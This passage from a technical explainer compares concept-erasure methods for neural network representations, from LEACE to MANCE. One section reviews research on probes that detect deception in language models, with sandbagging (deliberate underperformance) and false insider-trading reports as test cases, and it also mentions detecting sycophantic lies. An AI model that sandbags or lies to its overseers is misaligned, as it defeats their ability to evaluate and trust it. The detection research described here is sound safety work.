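| Domain | Before erasure | After erasing truth in definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Empirical facts | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (½, −½, 1, 0) |
| Fiction | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (½, −½, 0, 1) |

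The difference for empirical facts keeps 87% of its length, so a probe for them still works. Its cosine with the difference for fiction falls from 0.5 to 0.33, so transfer between the two gets worse. This happens even though one direction in this example is shared by all the domains and every other direction is specific to a single domain. If the general direction were stronger in some domains than in others, transfer would also worsen more for some domains than for others.

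Ying and colleagues support their inference with a mathematical model that assigns most of the capacity to directions shared by three to six domains. The model assumes that erasing a domain removes every direction it shares with others. LEACE instead deletes one direction for a yes-or-no property, and in the example half of the general component survives. The evidence is therefore stronger for directions at both extremes than for those in between.

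The shared structure can also change with training, so a projection fitted to one version of a model may not suit the next. Probes for factual and ethical truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the original 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the version its developers trained as a chatbot.

### Reading a direction and using it

Ying and colleagues also tested whether a model uses the truth directions. They added the directions to the internal vectors of a Llama model with eight billion parameters while it answered 1,024 factual questions. They compared the probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

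The specific directions raised the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's by about 5% on average, but the general direction lowered it by about 7%. The general direction made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so, and the sycophancy direction did even more harm. Ying and colleagues suggest that the questions were closer to the factual data behind most of the specific directions, whereas the general direction mixed in sycophancy.

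The effects were small and showed up more in the model's confidence than in its answers, but they are consistent with the results for phrase boundaries in BERT. A probe trained on all domains may detect the property well, but deleting or adding its direction does not reliably control the property.

### Keeping a few directions

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* does the opposite of erasure, keeping only a few directions that seem likely to work in other settings. Its probes were trained to detect deception on role-playing scenarios, and the tests included sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and false reports about insider trading.

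The researchers computed the 100 directions of greatest variance in the role-playing data. For each direction, they showed a language model the eight examples at each end and asked it to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how well it would generalize. No direction scored above 6, so they kept the 19 that scored 6 in each of two runs. This selection needed no test data.

| Probe | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
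|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, full representation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-playing, 19 selected directions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-playing, directions chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test domain itself | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The selected directions closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows for insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging. On a third test, the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, which left little to gain. All the results come from one model and one training dataset, and the researchers didn't delete the selected directions to see whether the model uses them.

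Simpler rules for choosing directions failed. The directions that mattered most to the original probe transferred no better than the full representation, which suggests that the probe had relied on features of the role-playing data. The directions that best separated honest from deceptive answers in the sandbagging data gave results below chance, possibly because some of them separate the two kinds of answer in both datasets but with opposite signs.

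Unlike erasure, selection does not require researchers to name and label every unwanted property. However, it discards far more of the representation than LEACE does, including any useful signal outside the chosen directions. It can also fail for the same reason as erasure, since a high-variance direction can contain two properties at once.

### Deleting directions during training

Researchers can also project out directions during training to influence what a model learns. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning, which uses automated plain-language descriptions to help identify unwanted concepts, then removes those concepts' directions during fine-tuning. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* cites the method as a way to reduce misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that conflicts with what the developers intended.

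A linear classifier shows why deletion during training can have a lasting effect. If P is an orthogonal projection, the classifier's score for a projected representation is

w·(Px) = (Pw)·x.

Only the part of the weights outside the deleted directions affects the score, so training never changes the weights along those directions. If they start at zero, they stay at zero, and the trained classifier gives the same scores with or without the projection.

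If the retailer's engineer deleted the difference between the topic averages, b + 0.8a, during training, removing the projection afterwards would not undo any damage, because the weights would still mix sentiment with topic.

A plain-language description may not distinguish this direction from the true topic direction b. The reviews with the highest values along b + 0.8a would nearly all be positive film reviews, and those with the lowest would be negative kitchen reviews. A person or a language model could reasonably call this direction "films versus kitchen goods" and delete it without noticing that it also separates praise from criticism.

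In a deep network, the layers before the projection can also change during training. *LEACE* suggests building concept scrubbing into training, but leaves open whether the network would learn to encode the concept in a nonlinear form that the projection would not remove. The model could then keep using the concept and remain accurate on the intended task, and a linear probe would not detect the concept.

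## Methods that try to keep the sentiment signal

Several methods aim to protect the sentiment that mean projection, SAL and LEACE would delete along with topic. An engineer can balance the reviews before estimating the topic direction, estimate the topic and sentiment directions together, or require the projection to preserve the covariance with sentiment. A newer method computes its edits without sentiment labels and limits how far, and in which directions, they can move a representation.

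### Balancing the reviews first

In the model x = s·a + t·b + noise, mean projection deletes b + ρa because film reviews in the archive are more positive than kitchen reviews. The engineer can prevent this by giving all four kinds of review the same total weight. For each topic, the engineer averages the positive and negative reviews separately, then takes the midpoint of the two averages. The difference between the film and kitchen midpoints is 2b, with no sentiment component. Deleting b leaves s·a + noise, and sentiment accuracy stays at 97.7% for every kind of review.

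But the surviving sentiment still reveals the topic of 88% of the archive, and a cleverer choice of direction can't solve this. Hiding topic from linear probes on the archive requires P(b + ρa) = 0. Removing everything that changes when only the topic changes requires Pb = 0. Subtracting the second condition from the first leaves

ρPa = 0,

so if ρ is not zero, a projection that meets both conditions deletes the sentiment direction too. In the following table, the topic columns give the accuracy of a logistic regression probe refitted to the archive or to a balanced mix of reviews:

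| Deleted | Sentiment, archive | Sentiment, balanced mix | Topic, archive | Topic, balanced mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, from balanced averages | 97.7% | 97.7% | 88% | 50% |
| b + 0.8a, from ordinary averages | 66.0% | 81.0% | 50% | 69% |
| Both directions | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Each of the first two projections hides topic only on the mix of reviews it was fitted on. If the retailer expects next year's reviews to be balanced, deleting b hides their topic and keeps their sentiment. But the X-rays that the hospitals want to share without revealing chest tubes still have the original correlation between chest tubes and diagnosis, so after a balanced fit the recipients could still infer a chest tube from the diagnosis.

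Balancing also requires sentiment labels for both categories, and the retailer had none for kitchen goods at first. It relies heavily on the rarer reviews. In the archive, each negative film review counts nine times as much as a positive one, which makes the random error in the estimated direction about 1.7 times as large as with ordinary averages. If the engineer instead keeps only 100 reviews of each kind and discards the other 1,600, the error is about 2.2 times as large as with ordinary averages.

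The closest experimental evidence comes from *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, which compares erasure methods on training data with different degrees of correlation. One task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in photographs while ignoring whether the background is water or land. After erasure with LEACE, worst-group accuracy (the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background) was 87.6% with balanced training data and 61.1% when bird and background matched in 90% of the training photographs. However, in the balanced condition the image network and the final classifier were also trained on balanced data, so we can't attribute the whole difference to a better erasure direction.

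An engineer who has balanced data may not need erasure. In the model, a least-squares sentiment classifier fitted to balanced reviews computes a·x and is right 97.7% of the time without projection. Deleting b is still useful when the representations are used for something other than a trained classifier, such as a search for similar texts.

### Pairs of texts

Balancing controls only for properties that someone has labelled. If film reviews are also longer and more formal than kitchen reviews, the balanced difference still contains length and formality. Counterfactual pairs, which are texts that differ only in the concept, avoid this problem. In the model, the average difference within such pairs is 2b, regardless of the correlation in the archive.

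The Swiss court summaries come close to this ideal, but a film review has no obvious equivalent about kitchen products. It is easier to keep the topic and reverse the sentiment, as in the matched texts that Du and colleagues used.

If the engineer had a language model rewrite each of the 2,000 reviews with the opposite verdict and added the rewrites to the archive, each category would have 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative texts, and half the texts in each category would be rewrites. Any stylistic trace of the rewriting would then cancel out of the difference between the topic averages, unless the model rewrites film reviews differently from kitchen reviews. Some reviews could not be reversed without changing the facts they report, such as one whose only complaint is that a pan's handle came off.

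Pairs give a better estimate of b, but they don't resolve the conflict between the two goals.

### Fitting both subspaces together

Joint subspace estimation (JSE), introduced in 2024, works on the correlated data directly. It assumes that topic and sentiment each occupy a linear subspace and that the two subspaces are at right angles. The procedure has two nested loops:

1. Fit one logistic regression for topic and one for sentiment at the same time, under the condition that their weight vectors are perpendicular.
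2. Delete the sentiment direction from a working copy of the representations and fit both regressions again. Repeat until no further direction qualifies as a sentiment direction.
3. If the topic direction found at that point qualifies as a topic direction, add it to the topic subspace. Delete the topic subspace from the original representations and return to step 1.
4. When no further topic direction qualifies, stop and fit a new sentiment classifier to the projected representations.

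A direction counts as a topic direction only if it passes two statistical tests. It must predict topic better than always guessing the more common topic would, and it must predict topic better than it predicts sentiment. INLP uses only the first test. In the two-direction model at ρ = 0.8, the direction that INLP deletes in its second round predicts sentiment better than topic (90.9% against 81.0%), so the second test would have prevented its deletion.

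Requiring the topic and sentiment directions to be perpendicular prevents much of the mixing even before the tests are applied. Tilting the topic direction from b towards a still improves the topic fit, but the sentiment direction has to turn by the same angle. It then begins to subtract topic from sentiment, which worsens the sentiment fit. In the model, the two effects cancel when topic and sentiment are equally strong, and the best pair of directions is then exactly b and a.

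They don't cancel if one property is stronger. For example, if topic moves the representations twice as far as sentiment does, a least-squares version of the joint fit gives a topic direction about 9 degrees from b, on the side opposite a. Removing that direction leaves some topic information in the sentiment value, although much less than an unconstrained classifier would use.

The researchers tested JSE on four tasks. In the artificial one, each example had 20 random numbers. One number determined the main-task label and another determined the concept label, both with some randomness, and the two numbers had a correlation of up to 0.9. The photographs of birds were the second task. The third was to recognize blond hair in celebrity photographs, with sex as the concept. The fourth used BERT to recognize contradictory sentence pairs, with two exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence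 as the concept. The test data had no correlation in any of the tasks. These are the worst-group accuracies after training on the most strongly correlated data:

| Method | Artificial data | Birds | Blond hair | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 68.4% | 72.4% | 55.3% | 49.7% |
| INLP | 47.1% | 71.8% | 57.4% | 48.1% |
| RLACE | 52.3% | 57.4% | 57.2% | 61.2% |
| LEACE | 51.0% | 61.1% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
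| JSE | 80.3% | 87.8% | 74.4% | 63.4% |

With balanced training data, these five rows differed by less than two percentage points on every task, so JSE's advantage comes from how it handles correlation.

INLP, RLACE and LEACE did worst on the groups that were most common in training. After LEACE, the bird classifier correctly classified 61.1% and 78.6% of the photographs in the two common groups, such as landbirds on land, and 91.1% and 95.4% in the two rare ones. Without erasure, it did better on the common groups, at 98.4% and 92.0%, than on the rare ones, at 77.5% and 72.9%. The model of the archive predicts the same reversal. The researchers likewise attribute the reversal to the mixing of features that Kumar and colleagues described.

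On text, JSE was no better than LEACE. Their average accuracies over the four groups were 79.9% and 79.8%, and RLACE was close behind at 78.3%. The errors fell on different groups, however:

| Method | Common groups | Rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| JSE | 93.9% and 88.2% | 74.0% and 63.4% |
| LEACE | 69.4% and 68.1% | 91.8% and 90.2% |

JSE apparently left some of the punctuation signal in place, while LEACE subtracted punctuation from the signal for contradiction. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning BERT on correlated data had made punctuation and contradiction overlap in its representations, which would violate the assumption behind JSE.

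A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained BERT only on sentence pairs without the exclamation marks, then applied erasure fitted to data that included them. This is the clean-classifier check that Kumar and colleagues recommend. JSE was the only method that caused no loss, and the others did more damage as the correlation increased. For the retailer, this favors a general-purpose embedding model over one fine-tuned on the archive, since fine-tuning could merge topic and sentiment before any projection.

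Moderate overlap did less harm. When the two directions in the artificial data were 75 degrees apart instead of 90, JSE removed a little of the main task and left a little of the concept, but still did better than the other methods. A small sample with a strong correlation was a bigger problem for JSE, because too few examples went against the correlation. INLP, by contrast, got worse with more data, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect that the main-task feature predicts the concept, and INLP then deletes that feature.

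JSE preserves sentiment but has the same drawback as balancing. If it finds b in the archive, a linear probe can still predict topic from the remaining sentiment, so JSE does not achieve linear guardedness there. Like balancing, it also uses labels for both properties. The researchers report that its accuracy was competitive with several methods that simply reweight the training examples, so an engineer who only needs correct sentiment predictions could use reweighting instead. JSE's advantage is that it also shows which directions the classifier can no longer use.

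### Preserving the covariance with sentiment

SPLICE achieves linear guardedness on the archive and tries to preserve sentiment as well. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* introduced it in 2025, and the version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year calls it SPLINCE. With Σ_xy for the covariance between the representations and the sentiment label, it imposes two conditions:

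PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy.

SPLICE uses a projection matrix P that satisfies two conditions. The first is the guardedness condition. The second keeps the covariance between sentiment and the score of every frozen linear classifier unchanged. For a classifier with weights w, this covariance is wᵀΣ_xy before the projection and wᵀPΣ_xy after it. Among all the matrices that satisfy both conditions, SPLICE uses the one that changes the representations least on average.

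*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) notes that preserving only the length of the covariance vector would be a weaker requirement. A projection could keep that length and still turn the vector away from the direction a frozen classifier uses.

In the retailer's archive, Σ_xz is proportional to b + ρa and Σ_xy to a + ρb. The first condition gives Pb = −ρPa. Substituting this into the second gives

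(1 − ρ²)Pa = a + ρb,

and the projected review, apart from noise, is

Px = (s − ρt)/(1 − ρ²) · (a + ρb).

The number in front of the vector contains s − ρt, the same mixture that mean projection and LEACE leave. SPLICE has only enlarged it. The covariance of s − ρt with s is 1 − ρ², so dividing by this number restores the original covariance of 1, but it multiplies the noise and the topic term by the same amount. These are the average scores of the frozen classifier a·x at ρ = 0.8:

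| Review | Share of archive | Before | LEACE | SPLICE | Accuracy after either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, positive | 45% | 1 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 62.3% |
| Film, negative | 5% | −1 | −1.43 | −5.00 | 99.8% |
| Kitchen, positive | 5% | 1 | 1.43 | 5.00 | 99.8% |
| Kitchen, negative | 45% | −1 | −0.16 | −0.56 | 62.3% |

After SPLICE, positive reviews still score 1 on average, but that average combines many film reviews at 0.56 with a few kitchen reviews at 5. SPLICE preserves the covariance, yet the classifier still gets more than a third of the matching reviews wrong. SPLICE also moves the vectors much further than LEACE does, with an average squared change of 9.7 compared with 2.0. As ρ approaches 1, the enlargement grows without limit. At ρ = 1 the two covariances are identical, so no projection can delete one and keep the other.

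The larger scale can still help a classifier refitted with a penalty on large weights, although by the equal-predictions theorem it makes no difference to one refitted without regularization. In the model at ρ = 0.8, the signal is about 4.3 times as long after SPLICE as after LEACE, so the penalty shrinks the scores less. Weakening the penalty would have a similar effect without adding distortion.

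The researchers tested SPLICE on two classification tasks with correlated labels: recognizing professors from biographies, and recognizing toxic messages in several languages after erasing information about the language. Classifiers refitted with regularization were more accurate after SPLICE than after LEACE. On the biographies, this advantage vanished with weaker regularization, so SPLICE had probably made the task information easier for a regularized classifier to use without preserving more of it.

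A frozen language model is a better use case, because nobody refits its last layer. In experiments with Llama models, the researchers tried to delete stereotyped gender, such as the association of "nurse" with women, and keep factual gender, as in "waitress". They measured how strongly the model's choice of pronoun depended on each. The figures for factual gender are exponentiated regression coefficients, which say by what factor the odds of one pronoun over the other change with the factual score. For Llama 3 8B, they were as follows:

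| Projection | Exponentiated coefficient | Coefficient | Share of original coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.02 | 2.95 | 100% |
| SAL | 3.50 | 1.25 | 43% |
| LEACE | 7.68 | 2.04 | 69% |
| SPLICE | 13.43 | 2.60 | 88% |

SPLICE preserved the most, though the logarithms in the third column make its lead over LEACE look smaller than the published figures do.

For Llama 2 7B, SPLICE raised the exponentiated coefficient from 15.71 to 24.27, a 16% increase in the coefficient itself. The model's pronouns then depended more on factual gender than before. That may be welcome if the aim is to reduce the role of stereotypes, but it changed the model's behavior, so it isn't preservation in the ordinary sense.

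The formula for Px shows how such an increase can arise even if SPLICE meets its condition exactly. The original score a·x was s, so regressing it on sentiment and topic gives coefficients of 1 and 0. After SPLICE at ρ = 0.8, the coefficients are 2.78 and −2.22. The covariance with sentiment stays the same only because the larger coefficient on s offsets the new negative one on t. Factual and stereotyped gender are also correlated, so the same mechanism may contribute to the increase in Llama 2. It can't be the whole explanation, since the coefficient fell in Llama 3. Users of SPLICE therefore have reason to check whether a negative dependence on the erased concept has replaced the original one.

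SPLICE was also less reliable in the middle layers of the models. An appendix reports results for projections at several layers, including a drop in accuracy on WinoBias, which tests whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to. The covariance condition applies only at the layer where the projection is made, so it doesn't control how the nonlinear layers that follow respond to the altered vectors. Enlarged vectors like those in the table may add to the problem.

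### Staying where real representations lie

All of these methods need someone to name and label the information worth keeping, but an engineer may not know in advance what that is. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar proposed MANCE (manifold-aware concept erasure) in July 2026 to protect properties that nobody has named. It rests on the hypothesis that representations of real texts lie close to a thin, possibly curved region of the representation space, called a manifold. Edits that stay in this region should do less damage to other concepts than edits that leave it.

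To erase topic, MANCE would edit each review as follows:

1. Train a small neural network to predict topic from the representations.
2. Find the unedited representations nearest to the review's current position, and use principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these neighbors vary.
3. Compute the direction in which the network's topic prediction changes fastest. Keep only the part that lies along the neighbors' main directions, giving more weight to the directions in which they vary most.
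4. Reduce the review's component along the resulting direction, but move the review by at most 10% of its average distance from its neighbors.

MANCE repeats steps 2 to 4 for 60 rounds and trains a new network every eight rounds. The directions differ from one review to the next, so the result is not a single projection. The MANCE+ variant applies LEACE first. LEACE equalizes only the class averages, so MANCE++ also deletes the two directions in which the spread of the representations differs most between the classes.

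The researchers tested the methods in 119 settings. Thirty-nine used text, with three concepts to erase from each of 13 language models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters: sycophancy, gender and safety. The other 80 used celebrity photographs, with 40 attributes to erase and two sets of control attributes for each. In every setting, the researchers trained a new neural network to recover the erased concept and used another probe to measure accuracy on control properties, such as profession when the erased concept was gender.

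The results on text are below. Leakage is the accuracy of the new network minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, in percentage points. A setting counts only if the control accuracy fell by no more than the stated limit. The fractions give the number of settings in which the method reduced the concept to chance, out of those within the limit:

| Method | Leakage, 1-point limit | At chance | Leakage, 5-point limit | At chance |
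|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5/38 | 18.6 | 5/39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 7/38 | 13.7 | 8/39 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13/39 | 4.0 | 13/39 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 13/35 | 1.8 | 24/39 |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 | 23/38 | 0.7 | 29/39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19/33 | 0.0 | 34/38 |

LEACE is designed to remove only linear information, so a nonlinear network can still recover much of the concept. The MANCE variants removed most of what remained with little damage to the controls. They differed most from Obliviator on gender, which is correlated with profession, a control. Under the five-point limit, MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance in 12 of 13 models, while Obliviator did so in none.

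The comparison has weaknesses. For each limit, the researchers chose the round with the least leakage on the test data, although a separate validation set would have been safer. This can favor a method that produces many intermediate versions over LEACE, which produces only one. The paper's figures for Obliviator are also inconsistent. In the comparison above, all 39 settings are within the one-point limit and leakage averages 4.3 points, but another table in the paper shows only 13 settings within the limit and a leakage of zero.

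The photographs are the more relevant test for correlated properties. For each attribute, one set of controls consisted of the five attributes most strongly correlated with it in the labels. For "male", these included wearing lipstick, with a correlation of about 0.8 in magnitude. The other set consisted of the five least correlated attributes. The table gives the number of attributes, out of 40, that each method could edit within the limit on control loss:

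| Controls | Limit | MANCE++ | Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least correlated | 1 point | 39 | 15 |
| Least correlated | 3 points | 40 | 29 |
| Most correlated | 1 point | 19 | 2 |
| Most correlated | 3 points | 34 | 15 |

MANCE++ did better throughout, but it too became less successful as correlation increased. With correlated controls, it exceeded the one-point limit for 21 of the 40 attributes.

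To test whether the manifold constraint matters, the researchers removed it from MANCE++. Leakage rose to between 5.7 and 10.0 points, and fewer settings stayed within the limits. They conclude that the constraint accounts for the gains. But the altered version also dropped the limit on how far a representation can move, and it multiplied every representation's component along the erasure direction by 29.31 before subtracting it. A factor of 1 would delete the component, while 29.31 reverses it and makes it about 28 times as large. MANCE++ also uses factors of that size, but only where the distance limit keeps the move small. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of following the manifold from that of taking small steps.

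Staying on the manifold would not protect sentiment for the retailer, because real reviews vary in sentiment and MANCE's constraint therefore allows edits along the sentiment direction. In the archive, the topic network would also learn that praise suggests a film, so the direction in which its output changes fastest would contain sentiment. MANCE+ and MANCE++ begin with LEACE, which deletes b + 0.8a and reduces sentiment accuracy to 66.0% before the first constrained edit. If any variant did hide topic from every classifier, the 60% ceiling on sentiment accuracy would apply.

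MANCE is also slower. Erasing gender from one language model's representations took about eight minutes on a current data-center graphics processor, compared with four seconds for LEACE. To process new texts, MANCE also has to search the original representations for neighbors, so the engineer has to keep them.

### Labels, guardedness and suitable uses

The choice between these methods depends largely on whether topic has to be hidden in the correlated archive itself:

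| Method | Labels needed | Linear guardedness on the archive | When it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced averages | Topic and sentiment, with enough reviews of all four kinds | No, only on a balanced mix | Sentiment must survive, and the correlation is not expected to last |
| Counterfactual pairs | Matched texts that differ only in topic, or rewritten texts that reverse the sentiment | No | The concept can change while the content stays the same, as with language |
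| JSE | Topic and sentiment | No, if it keeps the sentiment | The two directions are close to perpendicular, and many reviews break the pattern |
| SPLICE | Topic and sentiment | Yes | The classifier is frozen or strongly regularized, and the correlation is moderate |
| MANCE | Topic, plus sentiment to check how much damage each round does | Not guaranteed | Topic must be hidden from nonlinear classifiers, and the correlation is weak |
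| MANCE+ and MANCE++ | The same as for MANCE | Reached by LEACE at the start, but later edits can undo it | The same as for MANCE, when stronger erasure is worth an additional linear deletion |
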